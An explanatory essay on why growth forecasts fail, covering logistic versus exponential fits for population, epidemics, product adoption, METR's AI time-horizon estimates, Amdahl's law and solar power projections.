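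The link from technology to population failed. For most of history, better technology meant that more children survived and families stayed large. In the twentieth century, people who were richer, better educated and able to use contraception chose to have fewer children. The average was about five per woman in the 1960s and is a little over two now. (The 1960 article recommended families of just over two children, but predicted that this would require extraordinary efforts at control.) New ideas still made people richer, but no longer made them more numerous. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) presents the argument that this interrupted the cycle in which more people produced more ideas. He adds that AI might restart it by turning money into researchers.

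### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The table compares the 1960 formula with modern United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population in the formula | Actual population | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 0.9% |

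Judged only by the number of people, the formula seemed to work for more than thirty years. Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday, although the growth rate had been falling for about three decades. Population reflects all past growth, and the unusually fast growth of the 1960s had given it a lead that took decades to disappear.

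A plot of growth rate against population would have shown the line turning down by the late 1970s, some twenty years before population fell behind the theory's prediction. It would have given no warning before the growth rate peaked, because until then the rate was still rising with population, as the theory predicted.

Data on the separate links did give reason to doubt the hyperbola. Birth rates had been falling in France since about 1800 and across most of Europe since the late nineteenth century, and by 1945 demographers were calling this pattern the demographic transition. In 1958 the United Nations used birth and death rates in each region to project a population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, which was within about 2 per cent of the actual number. The hyperbola, published two years later, gave a figure for 2000 that was more than a tenth too high.

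## Can levelling off be seen in the curve before it happens?

Levelling off usually can't be seen in the curve before it happens. A logistic curve slows down so gradually at first that ordinary fluctuations hide the change, often until the process is more than halfway to its ceiling. Analysts who fit such a curve earlier than that tend to put the ceiling too close to their latest measurement.

### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

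On a logistic curve, the growth rate is still 99 per cent of its starting value when the process has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling. It falls to 90 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling, 75 per cent at a quarter and 50 per cent at half.

Suppose the number of heat pumps in a country follows a logistic curve, growing at first by 40 per cent a year. The last column shows how many there would be if growth continued at the rate in the first row.

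| Share of the ceiling reached | Years since 1% | Growth rate | Share if growth never slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 39.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 36% | 11% |
| 25% | 8.7 | 30% | 32% |
| 50% | 11.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 75% | 14.2 | 10% | 281% |

In the first six years the number of heat pumps rises tenfold, but the growth rate drops by less than 4 percentage points. If growth in a typical year differs from the curve by 10 points, average growth is expected to be less than 2 points lower in the second half of a six-year record than in the first, with a standard error of 8. In a record that runs to the inflection point, the expected difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 6. It reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after the inflection point.

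The height of the ceiling is harder still to estimate. On a logistic curve, a plot of the growth rate against the level is a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling. Suppose growth is 39 per cent at 100,000 heat pumps and 38 per cent at 200,000. The line then reaches zero at 4 million. If the second figure is 37 per cent, the ceiling is about 2 million, and if it is 38.5 per cent, nearly 8 million. If it is still 39 per cent, the line is flat and gives no ceiling. Fermi similarly extended a line to zero, but his ratio had already fallen by more than half with 20 layers to go.

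Debecker and Modis measured this uncertainty in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), using about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. The rule assumes that the process is logistic.

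### When growth slows only near the ceiling

Many processes have a ceiling but don't follow a logistic curve. Stuart Armstrong's *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (2021) argues that forecasters should think about what slows the growth, which he calls the dampening term. "Sigmoid" is a general name for S-shaped curves, and all those considered here follow

dx/dt = k × H(x) × x,

where k is the initial growth rate and H is the dampening term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve with ceiling L, H is 1 − x/L, so it falls steadily from the start. That suits a disease that spreads among people who meet at random, since each infection leaves slightly fewer people to infect. But real people mostly meet the same friends and colleagues, and change their habits during an epidemic.

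*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which H stays at exactly 1 until the process reaches half its ceiling, then starts to fall. Growth is purely exponential up to that point, so curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical up to a level of 0.25. Even with unlimited perfect measurements below that level, no one could tell them apart.

When the first people to adopt a technology differ from those who might adopt it later, early sales show how fast enthusiasts buy, but not whether anyone else will. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population made up of a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity and incubation times differed between the two simulations, but the case counts matched for 18 days before separating widely. A logistic curve fitted to those 18 days would still have produced a definite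 ceiling, because the formula always has one.

### A turning point that stays close to the present

When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a growing simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the forecast date until the epidemic reached its real inflection point. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend to be about twice the current level.

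In another test, they took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because their method assumed at the start that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, which averages exactly 1 before any data come in.

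Forecasters of oil production have made this mistake for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly announced that the world peak was close, while production kept rising. A paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections. By September 2021, Sandberg and colleagues put the actual number at ten times that or more. They say they had no complete set of Covid forecasts, so these failures don't show how often such forecasts go wrong.

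### The bias in forecasts of new products

Marketing researchers have better evidence, because they have fitted the same model to many products. In 1969 Frank Bass proposed that

new buyers per year = (p + qN/m) × (m − N),

where N is the number of people who have already bought the product and m is the ceiling, the number who ever will. The coefficient p measures how readily people buy without being influenced by earlier buyers, and so works as an outside driver. The coefficient q measures the strength of imitation, which is the loop.

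Suppose 10,000 households in a town will eventually buy a dishwasher, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.38. At first, they buy 300 a year. When 3,000 households own one, the rate is (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.3) × 7,000, or about 1,000 a year. Sales peak when around 4,600 households own one, and fall to about 670 a year by the time 8,000 do.

In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted this model to 12 innovations and re-estimated it as they added later observations. On average, when the number of adopters so far rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent and the estimate of q fell by about 10 per cent. With a correct model and enough data, later observations should make the estimates more precise without consistently moving them in one direction.

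To find out whether the model was wrong for these products, they also simulated sales that followed the Bass equation exactly, apart from random noise. The estimates still drifted by about the same amount. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, the method could put the ceiling 20 per cent too low and q 30 per cent too high. This happens because a low ceiling with strong imitation produces almost the same early sales as a high ceiling with weak imitation. The bias was worse when the data were noisier, the series was shorter, or sales were further from the ceiling.

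An error of 20 per cent is small compared with the errors in the oil and Covid forecasts. But in these simulations the researchers knew they had the right equation, which forecasters rarely know.

### Why nobody can forecast an epidemic's peak precisely

In an epidemic, the number of infected people stops growing when R falls to 1. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which a lockdown lowers R. People start staying at home at a certain rate and some later go out again, so the share in circulation falls and then settles. The lockdown ends the growth only if that share settles low enough.

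For example, suppose R starts at 3, patients are infectious for five days on average, and people start staying at home at a rate of 20 per cent a day. In one country, 30 per cent of people remain in circulation in the long run, which brings R down to 0.9. In another, slightly more people go out again, so 37 per cent remain and R settles at 1.1.

After five days R has halved in both countries, and the numbers of infected people differ by only 4 per cent. Infections peak on about day 11 in the first country but keep growing in the second, at least until immunity builds up. By day 60 the second country has more than nine times as many infected people as the first.

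Castro and colleagues found the same difficulty when they fitted their model to data from Spain's first wave of Covid-19. They could not tell from the slowdown in new infections when the peak would come or whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. Better data would not have solved this, since the forecasts also diverged when they used artificial data without errors. They concluded that forecasts are reliable over a short period, and that beyond it forecasters can give only the probabilities of different outcomes.

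### A sigmoid for AI

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models complete half the time. They used 15 models that had each been the best available, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' curve put it on 6 June 2025, about five months before the last model in their data.

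They don't state the ceiling, but we can estimate it from their other results. A logistic curve that is steepest on 6 June 2025 and levels off at about 210 minutes has almost the same average error as their curve. The best model in their data was already at about 160 minutes.

The result depends heavily on how they measured errors. They minimised the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits a line to the logarithms. With raw horizons, an error of 16 minutes counts the same for every model, though it is 10 per cent of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and three times GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes. The curve can therefore be badly wrong about early models while adding very little to the total error. With a ceiling of 210 minutes, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute.

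Logarithms are better here because uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR's curve was not meant to minimise that error.

They also proposed a model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

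"Base" is a model's ability without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is what training in such reasoning adds, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a new technology can keep the total growing after an older one levels off. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would then level off.

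The two models gave different forecasts for 2026. The single sigmoid had little room left to grow, while the two-part model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July. Ge and colleagues called their work a competing hypothesis and said continued exponential growth was also plausible. They warned that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, that their two-part model had more parameters than METR's, and that nobody had validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply.

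### What the next models did

METR had already estimated a horizon above the sigmoid's ceiling of three and a half hours. *How to game the METR plot* gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. The 95 per cent interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the estimate did not rule out that ceiling.

The next results left much less doubt. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, METR put GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. Both models came out in February 2026. METR later corrected its curve-fitting method, which lowered the Opus 4.6 figure to about 12 hours, and put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cautions that such estimates depend more on modelling choices as AI models approach the limits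 of the test.

The newer figures also come from METR's enlarged task set, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 5.4 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is still more than twice that.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* claims that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic effectively debunked the paper on the day it appeared. Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) lists the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of forecasts that solar power was about to level off. The criticism of the ceiling is fair, but the new measurements did not confirm METR's original exponential either. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, they would have reached about 3.1 hours by February 2026, and the sigmoid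 gives about 3.0. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was roughly four times as long as either forecast, and the change of task set explains only part of the gap.

A faster exponential does better, but the newsletter's claim that horizons were now doubling every month and a half rests on the jump between two models. A single result, even an unusually good or disappointing one, is weak evidence of a new growth rate or a ceiling.

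Ge and colleagues were right that the data they used could not establish exponential growth. METR had cited an R² of 0.98 for its exponential, meaning that the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. But the horizons had risen more than a thousandfold, and almost any smoothly rising line captures most of such a large increase, so a curve that bends slightly up or down could score nearly as well. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes, including accelerating growth and an S-curve, and finds that the data barely separate them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds that several accelerating curves fit about equally well.

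The version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a more definite title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past and does not mention the later models. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and this episode shows the need for them.

### What a curve can show

A curve can show that growth has slowed if the growth rate falls and stays down, but a short fall isn't enough. METR's horizons grew slowly for more than a year after GPT-4 came out. Someone who fitted an S-curve at the end of that period, just before growth sped up, could easily have found a ceiling.

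The scale can also create a false slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a steady improvement in ability would raise horizons quickly through that range and more slowly afterwards.

The best safeguard is to test the curve on later data. Analysts should first choose a cutoff date and a measure of error. They then fit an exponential and an S-curve to the data up to that date, write down both forecasts, and compare them with the next several measurements.

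In the heat pump example, an exponential fitted at the inflection point grows by 34 per cent a year. Two years later it is 43 per cent above the true logistic curve. With yearly fluctuations of 10 points, that gap is more than twice the typical forecast error, so two more years of data would usually show that growth had slowed. When sales have reached only a tenth of the ceiling, the forecasts differ by 9 per cent after two years and the typical error is about 16 per cent, so analysts would learn almost nothing from the same test.

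Even after the inflection point, the ceiling can remain uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues drew curves that are identical up to that point but level off at anywhere from 1.3 to 2 times its height. To estimate the ceiling more precisely, forecasters need to know what limits the growth, such as the number of homes that could still install a heat pump.

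## What limits will stop the loop, and how far away are they?

A loop stops growing when it uses up what it feeds on, reaches a physical or logical maximum, or runs short of an input whose supply it doesn't increase. Analysts who know which limit applies can often calculate the ceiling while growth still looks exponential. For example, a census and an estimate of R give a rough idea of how many people an epidemic will infect.

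### Running out of people to infect

Suppose a disease reaches a large population in which nobody is immune, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and people who recover stay immune. If R is 2, each patient infects only one other person once half the population has caught the disease, because half the people they would have infected can't catch it again. In general, if a share s of people can still catch the disease, each patient infects R × s others. New infections stop growing when R × s = 1, which happens when a share 1 − 1/R of the population has caught the disease. Epidemiologists call this share the herd immunity threshold.

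More people catch the disease after that. Let z be the share who have caught it by the end. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives z by counting transmissions. In a population of N people, zN patients each transmit the disease R times on average, including to people who are already immune. That is Rz transmissions per member of the population. If they land at random, the number each person receives follows a Poisson distribution, and a share e^(−Rz) of people receive none. These are the people who escape, so

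z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

For R = 2, putting z = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.86. Putting 0.86 back in gives 0.82, then 0.81, and the values settle at the solution, 0.80.

| R | Share infected when growth stops | Share infected by the end | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 9 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27 |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 19 |

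The difference, called the overshoot, arises because the epidemic is at its largest when growth stops. With R at 2, about 15 per cent of the population is infected then. Each of these patients infects, on average, slightly less than one other person, so the epidemic shrinks slowly at first and reaches another 30 per cent of the population before it ends. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues, 2023) proved that the overshoot in this model is at most 29.8 per cent, when R is 2.15. At higher values of R the overshoot is smaller, because most people have already caught the disease by the peak.

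They compared the model with the first wave of Covid-19 in Manaus, Brazil, where the virus spread with few restrictions. R was about 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot of 29 per cent. Antibody data gave 30 per cent. However, in the same data about 36 per cent of people had been infected when growth stopped and 66 per cent by the end of the wave, whereas the model predicts 57 and 86 per cent. Both predictions were about 20 points too high, and because the overshoot is the difference between them, the errors cancelled out.

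### Behaviour and uneven contact

Such errors may arise because people change their habits. *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission* points out that the simple derivation assumes people are as easy to infect late in the epidemic as at the start. *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) considers the opposite extreme, in which people protect themselves very quickly and completely as infections rise. The overshoot then disappears, so if R is 2, the epidemic ends with 50 per cent of people infected instead of 80 per cent.

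Uneven contact also lowers both numbers. Suppose half the population has three times as many contacts as the other half, and R is still 2. The sociable half catch the disease sooner, and they would also have spread it most. Growth stops when 38 per cent of the population has caught it (53 per cent of the sociable half and 22 per cent of the others). By the end, 63 per cent of the population has caught it. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, allowed for differences in age and social activity and put the threshold for Covid-19 at about 40 per cent. They also warned that very strict restrictions leave too few people immune, so infections surge again if governments lift the restrictions too quickly.

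These corrections are hard to apply during an epidemic. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér consider differences in susceptibility almost impossible to measure (*A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, 2023). *An Ultrametric Random Walk Model for Disease Spread* reports that in late April 2020 the Swedish health authority, relying on models by Britton, expected Sweden to approach herd immunity in May. Sweden had not done so by the end of June.

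R is uncertain too. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* uses estimates of 1.4 to 1.8 for Covid-19, which put the threshold between 29 and 44 per cent. That range is wide for making health policy, but much narrower than the tenfold error in the curve-fitted forecast of July 2020.

### Physical and logical ceilings

Most solar cells have a single junction, meaning that one material absorbs the light. Each material needs a fixed minimum energy, its band gap, to free an electron. Light with less energy passes through, and any energy above the minimum turns into heat. A material with a small band gap therefore captures more of the light but wastes more of the energy in it. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser showed how to calculate the best compromise, which converts about 33.7 per cent of ordinary sunlight into electricity. The limit for silicon is lower, at 29.4 per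 cent, according to a paper cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025*.

The records are already close to these limits. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) gives 28.1 per cent for the best large silicon cell, so silicon can improve by less than 5 per cent of its present efficiency. The best single-junction cell of any material in *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) is a gallium arsenide cell that reached 29.1 per cent in October 2018.

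This ceiling applies only to efficiency, and the price of solar power also depends on many other things. If record silicon cells reached their limit and cost no more to make, the cost per watt would fall by about 4 per cent. Farmer and Lafond estimated that the cost of solar modules falls by 10 per cent a year, so this gain equals about five months of progress. Prices could keep falling for years, because manufacturers can use less material and build cheaper factories.

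Anything measured as a share of a maximum has a similar ceiling, because by definition it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic arithmetic of an AI model. If a kernel is 50 per cent efficient, engineers can at most double its efficiency, however quickly it improved before.

### When a new design replaces the old one

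A limit on one design may not apply to others that do the same job. A tandem solar cell has a layer of perovskite, a different light-absorbing material, on top of the silicon. The perovskite captures high-energy light and lets the rest through, so less energy turns into heat. pv magazine reports a record efficiency of 35.2 per cent, which is above the limit for any single-junction cell. Cells with more layers can be more efficient, but even an unlimited number of layers could not convert much more than two thirds of ordinary sunlight.

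Airspeed records show the same pattern over a longer period. In April 1939 a piston-engined propeller plane, the Messerschmitt Me 209, flew at 469 mph. Propellers lose efficiency when the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound, and the fastest piston-engined planes have since reached only about 530 mph in level flight. A 1939 forecast that such planes would never exceed 550 mph would still be right today, but the same forecast for all aircraft would have failed by 1945, when a Gloster Meteor jet flew at 606 mph.

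Progress then sped up. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until just before the Fairey Delta 2, a jet that reached 1,132 mph in 1956. From then until 1965, the record rose by 129 mph a year. AI Impacts also found that the annual increase in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 mph around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

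The official speed record for crewed planes with air-breathing engines has stood at 2,193 mph since a Lockheed SR-71 set it in 1976. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander suggests that an engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. The economist's prediction matters here because faster flight was already possible. A crewed rocket plane, the X-15, had flown at more than twice the SR-71's record speed in 1967, but few people had a use for such speed that justified the cost.

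### Amdahl's law

A loop can also slow down because it improves only part of the work. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days to develop and test a new battery material, with 90 spent on calculations and 10 on charging and discharging a sample. If computers become ten times as fast, the calculations take 9 days and the whole project takes 19, which is 5.3 times as fast as at first. If computers become a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, which is 9.2 times as fast as at first. Even with instant calculations the project would take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

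In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the time falls from 1 to (1 − p) + p/s, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − p). The formula is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split a task among several processors. The last few per cent of the work greatly affect the limit, which is 10 if computers can speed up 90 per cent of the work, 20 for 95 per cent and 100 for 99 per cent.

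A slow step in a self-reinforcing process usually limits how fast the process grows, but the level can keep rising. If each new battery helps to develop the next, a tenfold speed-up cuts the generation time to a tenth and, with the same R, raises the growth rate tenfold. The limit from the slow step applies only while people keep doing the work in the same way. If better calculations let the laboratory test one sample instead of three, the slow step takes less time too.

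### Complements and substitutes

Whether a scarce input becomes a bottleneck depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If bakers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and bakeries respond by using 5 per cent more machines per baker, σ is 0.5. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

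A standard formula for output from two equally important inputs, x and y, is

output = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of xy. In the table, x stays at 1 while y increases from 1.

| σ | Output when y is 10 | Output when y is 100 | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
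| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law for a task split into two equal halves. Any σ below 1 produces a ceiling, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it may never matter. So even if two inputs are complements, growth will not necessarily stop soon.

Estimates of σ usually come from modest price changes, and producers may find it much harder to adapt to a hundredfold change in one input. Adapting also takes time. A bakery can't replace a baker with a machine this week, but it may when it next refits its kitchen. Cunningham and colleagues describe the available findings on σ for researchers and computing power in AI research as inconclusive.

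### How a bottleneck ends a growth spurt

Cunningham and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show how a growth spurt in AI could end. In their example, training a model requires two processes, and AI helps to improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the computing cost of each is one divided by its efficiency. The costs add up, so the overall efficiency, A, follows

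1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. Raising A₂ alone tenfold brings A to 0.91. Raising it a hundredfold brings A to 0.99, so a hundredfold improvement in one process slightly less than doubles the efficiency of the whole.

The spurt can be larger if the second process accounts for most of the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the second process starts with 90 per cent of the cost and that overall efficiency at first grows by 10 per cent a year. Each 1 per cent gain in the second process's efficiency directly speeds up its improvement by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency speeds it up by another 1.2 per cent.

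| Improvement in the second process | Overall improvement | Growth in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% a year |
| 4.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 15% a year |
| 10-fold | 5.3-fold | 12% a year |
| 100-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.3% a year |

At the start, E for the second process is 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.9, or about 1.6, so a researcher who measured it then would be right to report self-sustaining acceleration. But as the second process uses fewer resources, it makes up less of the total, and each further improvement to it has less effect on the whole. Overall growth peaks once efficiency has roughly tripled, though efficiency could still triple again before reaching the ceiling.

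The calculation keeps A₁ fixed, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Once the second process takes few resources, researchers have good reason to move to the first, and AI may learn to help with it too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster. Progress is more likely to stall if the remaining work, such as designing new model architectures, takes a lot of resources to check.

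### From a limit to a forecast

You can estimate when a process will reach its ceiling by counting the doublings left. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million have caught a disease with an R of 2, and infections double every three days. Growth stops at about 500,000 infections, which is 5,000 times the current number, or 12.3 doublings away. That would take about 37 days at a constant rate, but it takes somewhat longer because growth slows on the way. If uneven contact lowers the ceiling to 38 per cent of the city, the date comes only about a day earlier. For a process that doubles every seven years, however, an error of a factor of two in the ceiling moves the date by seven years.

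A limit may be temporary if the loop expands the supply of the scarce input. A rumour does not create more pupils to hear it, but a growing industry can pay for more of what it needs. In the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers ran short of purified silicon, and its price rose more than tenfold. The high price funded new silicon plants, and after 2008 the price collapsed. The shortage delayed growth for years because the plants took time to build, but it did not set a permanent ceiling.

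If the loop cannot expand the input, a substitute may remove the limit. The best evidence for a substitute is a version that already works, even badly. In August 1939, four months after the Me 209's speed record, the German company Heinkel flew the first jet aircraft. It was slower than the best propeller planes, but its engine did not have the limit that propellers did. Without a working prototype, a substitute can take a long time to arrive. AI Impacts finds that the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, plateaued for 27 years from 1988.

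## What does the record of technologies say about how long growth lasts?

The record shows no typical lifespan for growth in a technology, which can last for half a century or stall after a decade or two. Growth in solar power and computer chips continued despite many forecasts that it was about to end, while nuclear power grew far less than forecasters expected. If nobody understands what drives a trend, its age gives a rough idea of how much longer it will last.

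### The solar loop

Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. A common rule of thumb is that the cost falls by about 20 per cent each time the total amount ever made doubles. Whether this loop can sustain exponential growth by itself depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price.

Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. For cumulative output to keep doubling at regular intervals, yearly sales must also double each time. A 20 per cent price cut must therefore double sales, which requires an elasticity of ln 2 / −ln 0.8, or about 3.1. Multiplying the elasticities of the two links gives E for the whole loop.

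| Elasticity of demand | Rise in sales after a 20% price cut | E | Growth from the loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.32 | Slows down |
| 2 | 56% | 0.64 | Slows down |
| 3.1 | 100% | 1 | Exponential |
| 4 | 144% | 1.29 | Accelerates |

These figures are calculated from the 20 per cent rule, not taken from published measurements, and they overstate the strength of the loop because buyers also pay for land, wiring and labour. If panels account for 40 per cent of the cost of a solar plant, cutting their price by 20 per cent makes the plant only 8 per cent cheaper. That would double sales only if the price elasticity of demand were more than 8.

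### How much of the push came from subsidies?

The loop seems to pass this test at first. Farmer and Lafond report that solar energy grew by 42.5 per cent a year from 1983 to 2013, while module prices fell by about 10 per cent a year. Dividing the logarithmic rate of growth by the logarithmic rate of price decline gives an apparent elasticity of 3.4.

But governments were paying people to buy panels during much of that time. Germany, for example, guaranteed owners for 20 years a price for their electricity well above the market rate. If the true elasticity was 2, outside drivers such as subsidies and rising incomes must have raised demand at any given price by about 15 per cent a year. The record of prices and sales fits this explanation and a loop that needed no outside help equally well.

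A sudden change in policy is more informative. In mid-2025 China replaced fixed tariffs for new solar plants with competitive auctions. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) describes a rush to finish projects before the change and a slowdown after it. According to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026), the research firm BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 gigawatts (GW) in 2026, down from 383 GW in 2025.

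That is a fall of 37 per cent, partly because the rush moved projects from 2026 into 2025. The average for the two years is 313 GW, slightly below the roughly 330 GW that PV Tech's figures imply for 2024. Solar power has also started to limit its own sales, through a balancing loop that cheaper panels alone can't remove. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) explains that several large markets are close to saturation, so operators more often have to switch plants off to protect the grid, and they earn less for the electricity they sell.

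### Two decades of low projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, drew a well-known graph comparing its solar projections with what happened. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay flat.

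The 2018 edition was even more cautious. In its main scenario, yearly installations declined to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Actual yearly installations had reached between 605 and 664 GW by 2025, depending on the source, which is about seven times the level projected for 2035.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked every edition from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. The projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar power were much too low. The highest projection of annual solar installations in any edition was 657 GW for 2040, in a 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions. Installations had almost reached that level by 2025, and SolarPower Europe, an industry association, counted slightly more.

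The agency has replied that critics misunderstand the Outlook. It told the German broadcaster DW that the Outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies, and that the agency publishes a separate five-year forecast for renewables. This is a fair defence of the main scenario, because if a scenario assumes no new policies and governments then add some, installations should exceed it.

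The defence works less well for scenarios that start from a climate target and work out how to meet it, since these already assume strong policies. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* finds that solar installations far exceeded those scenarios too. Nuclear power has trailed every one of them since 2010. The University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020* also finds that the agency was too optimistic about nuclear power. So the agency underestimated solar power, which was getting cheaper, and overestimated nuclear power, which wasn't.

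Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In climate scenarios described in Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, solar power supplies about 5 to 17 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050. It already supplied more than 8 per cent in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

### Forecasts that were too high

Extending the old trend would also have gone wrong, because it would have overestimated solar's growth. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it would supply 20 per cent of all the world's energy by 2027, though they stressed that this was only an extrapolation. On that path, it would have reached roughly a tenth by 2025. Its actual share was far smaller, because it supplied only 8 per cent of electricity, and electricity is only part of all energy. Solar generation grew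 by about 27 per cent in 2025, well below the earlier rate of 42.5 per cent.

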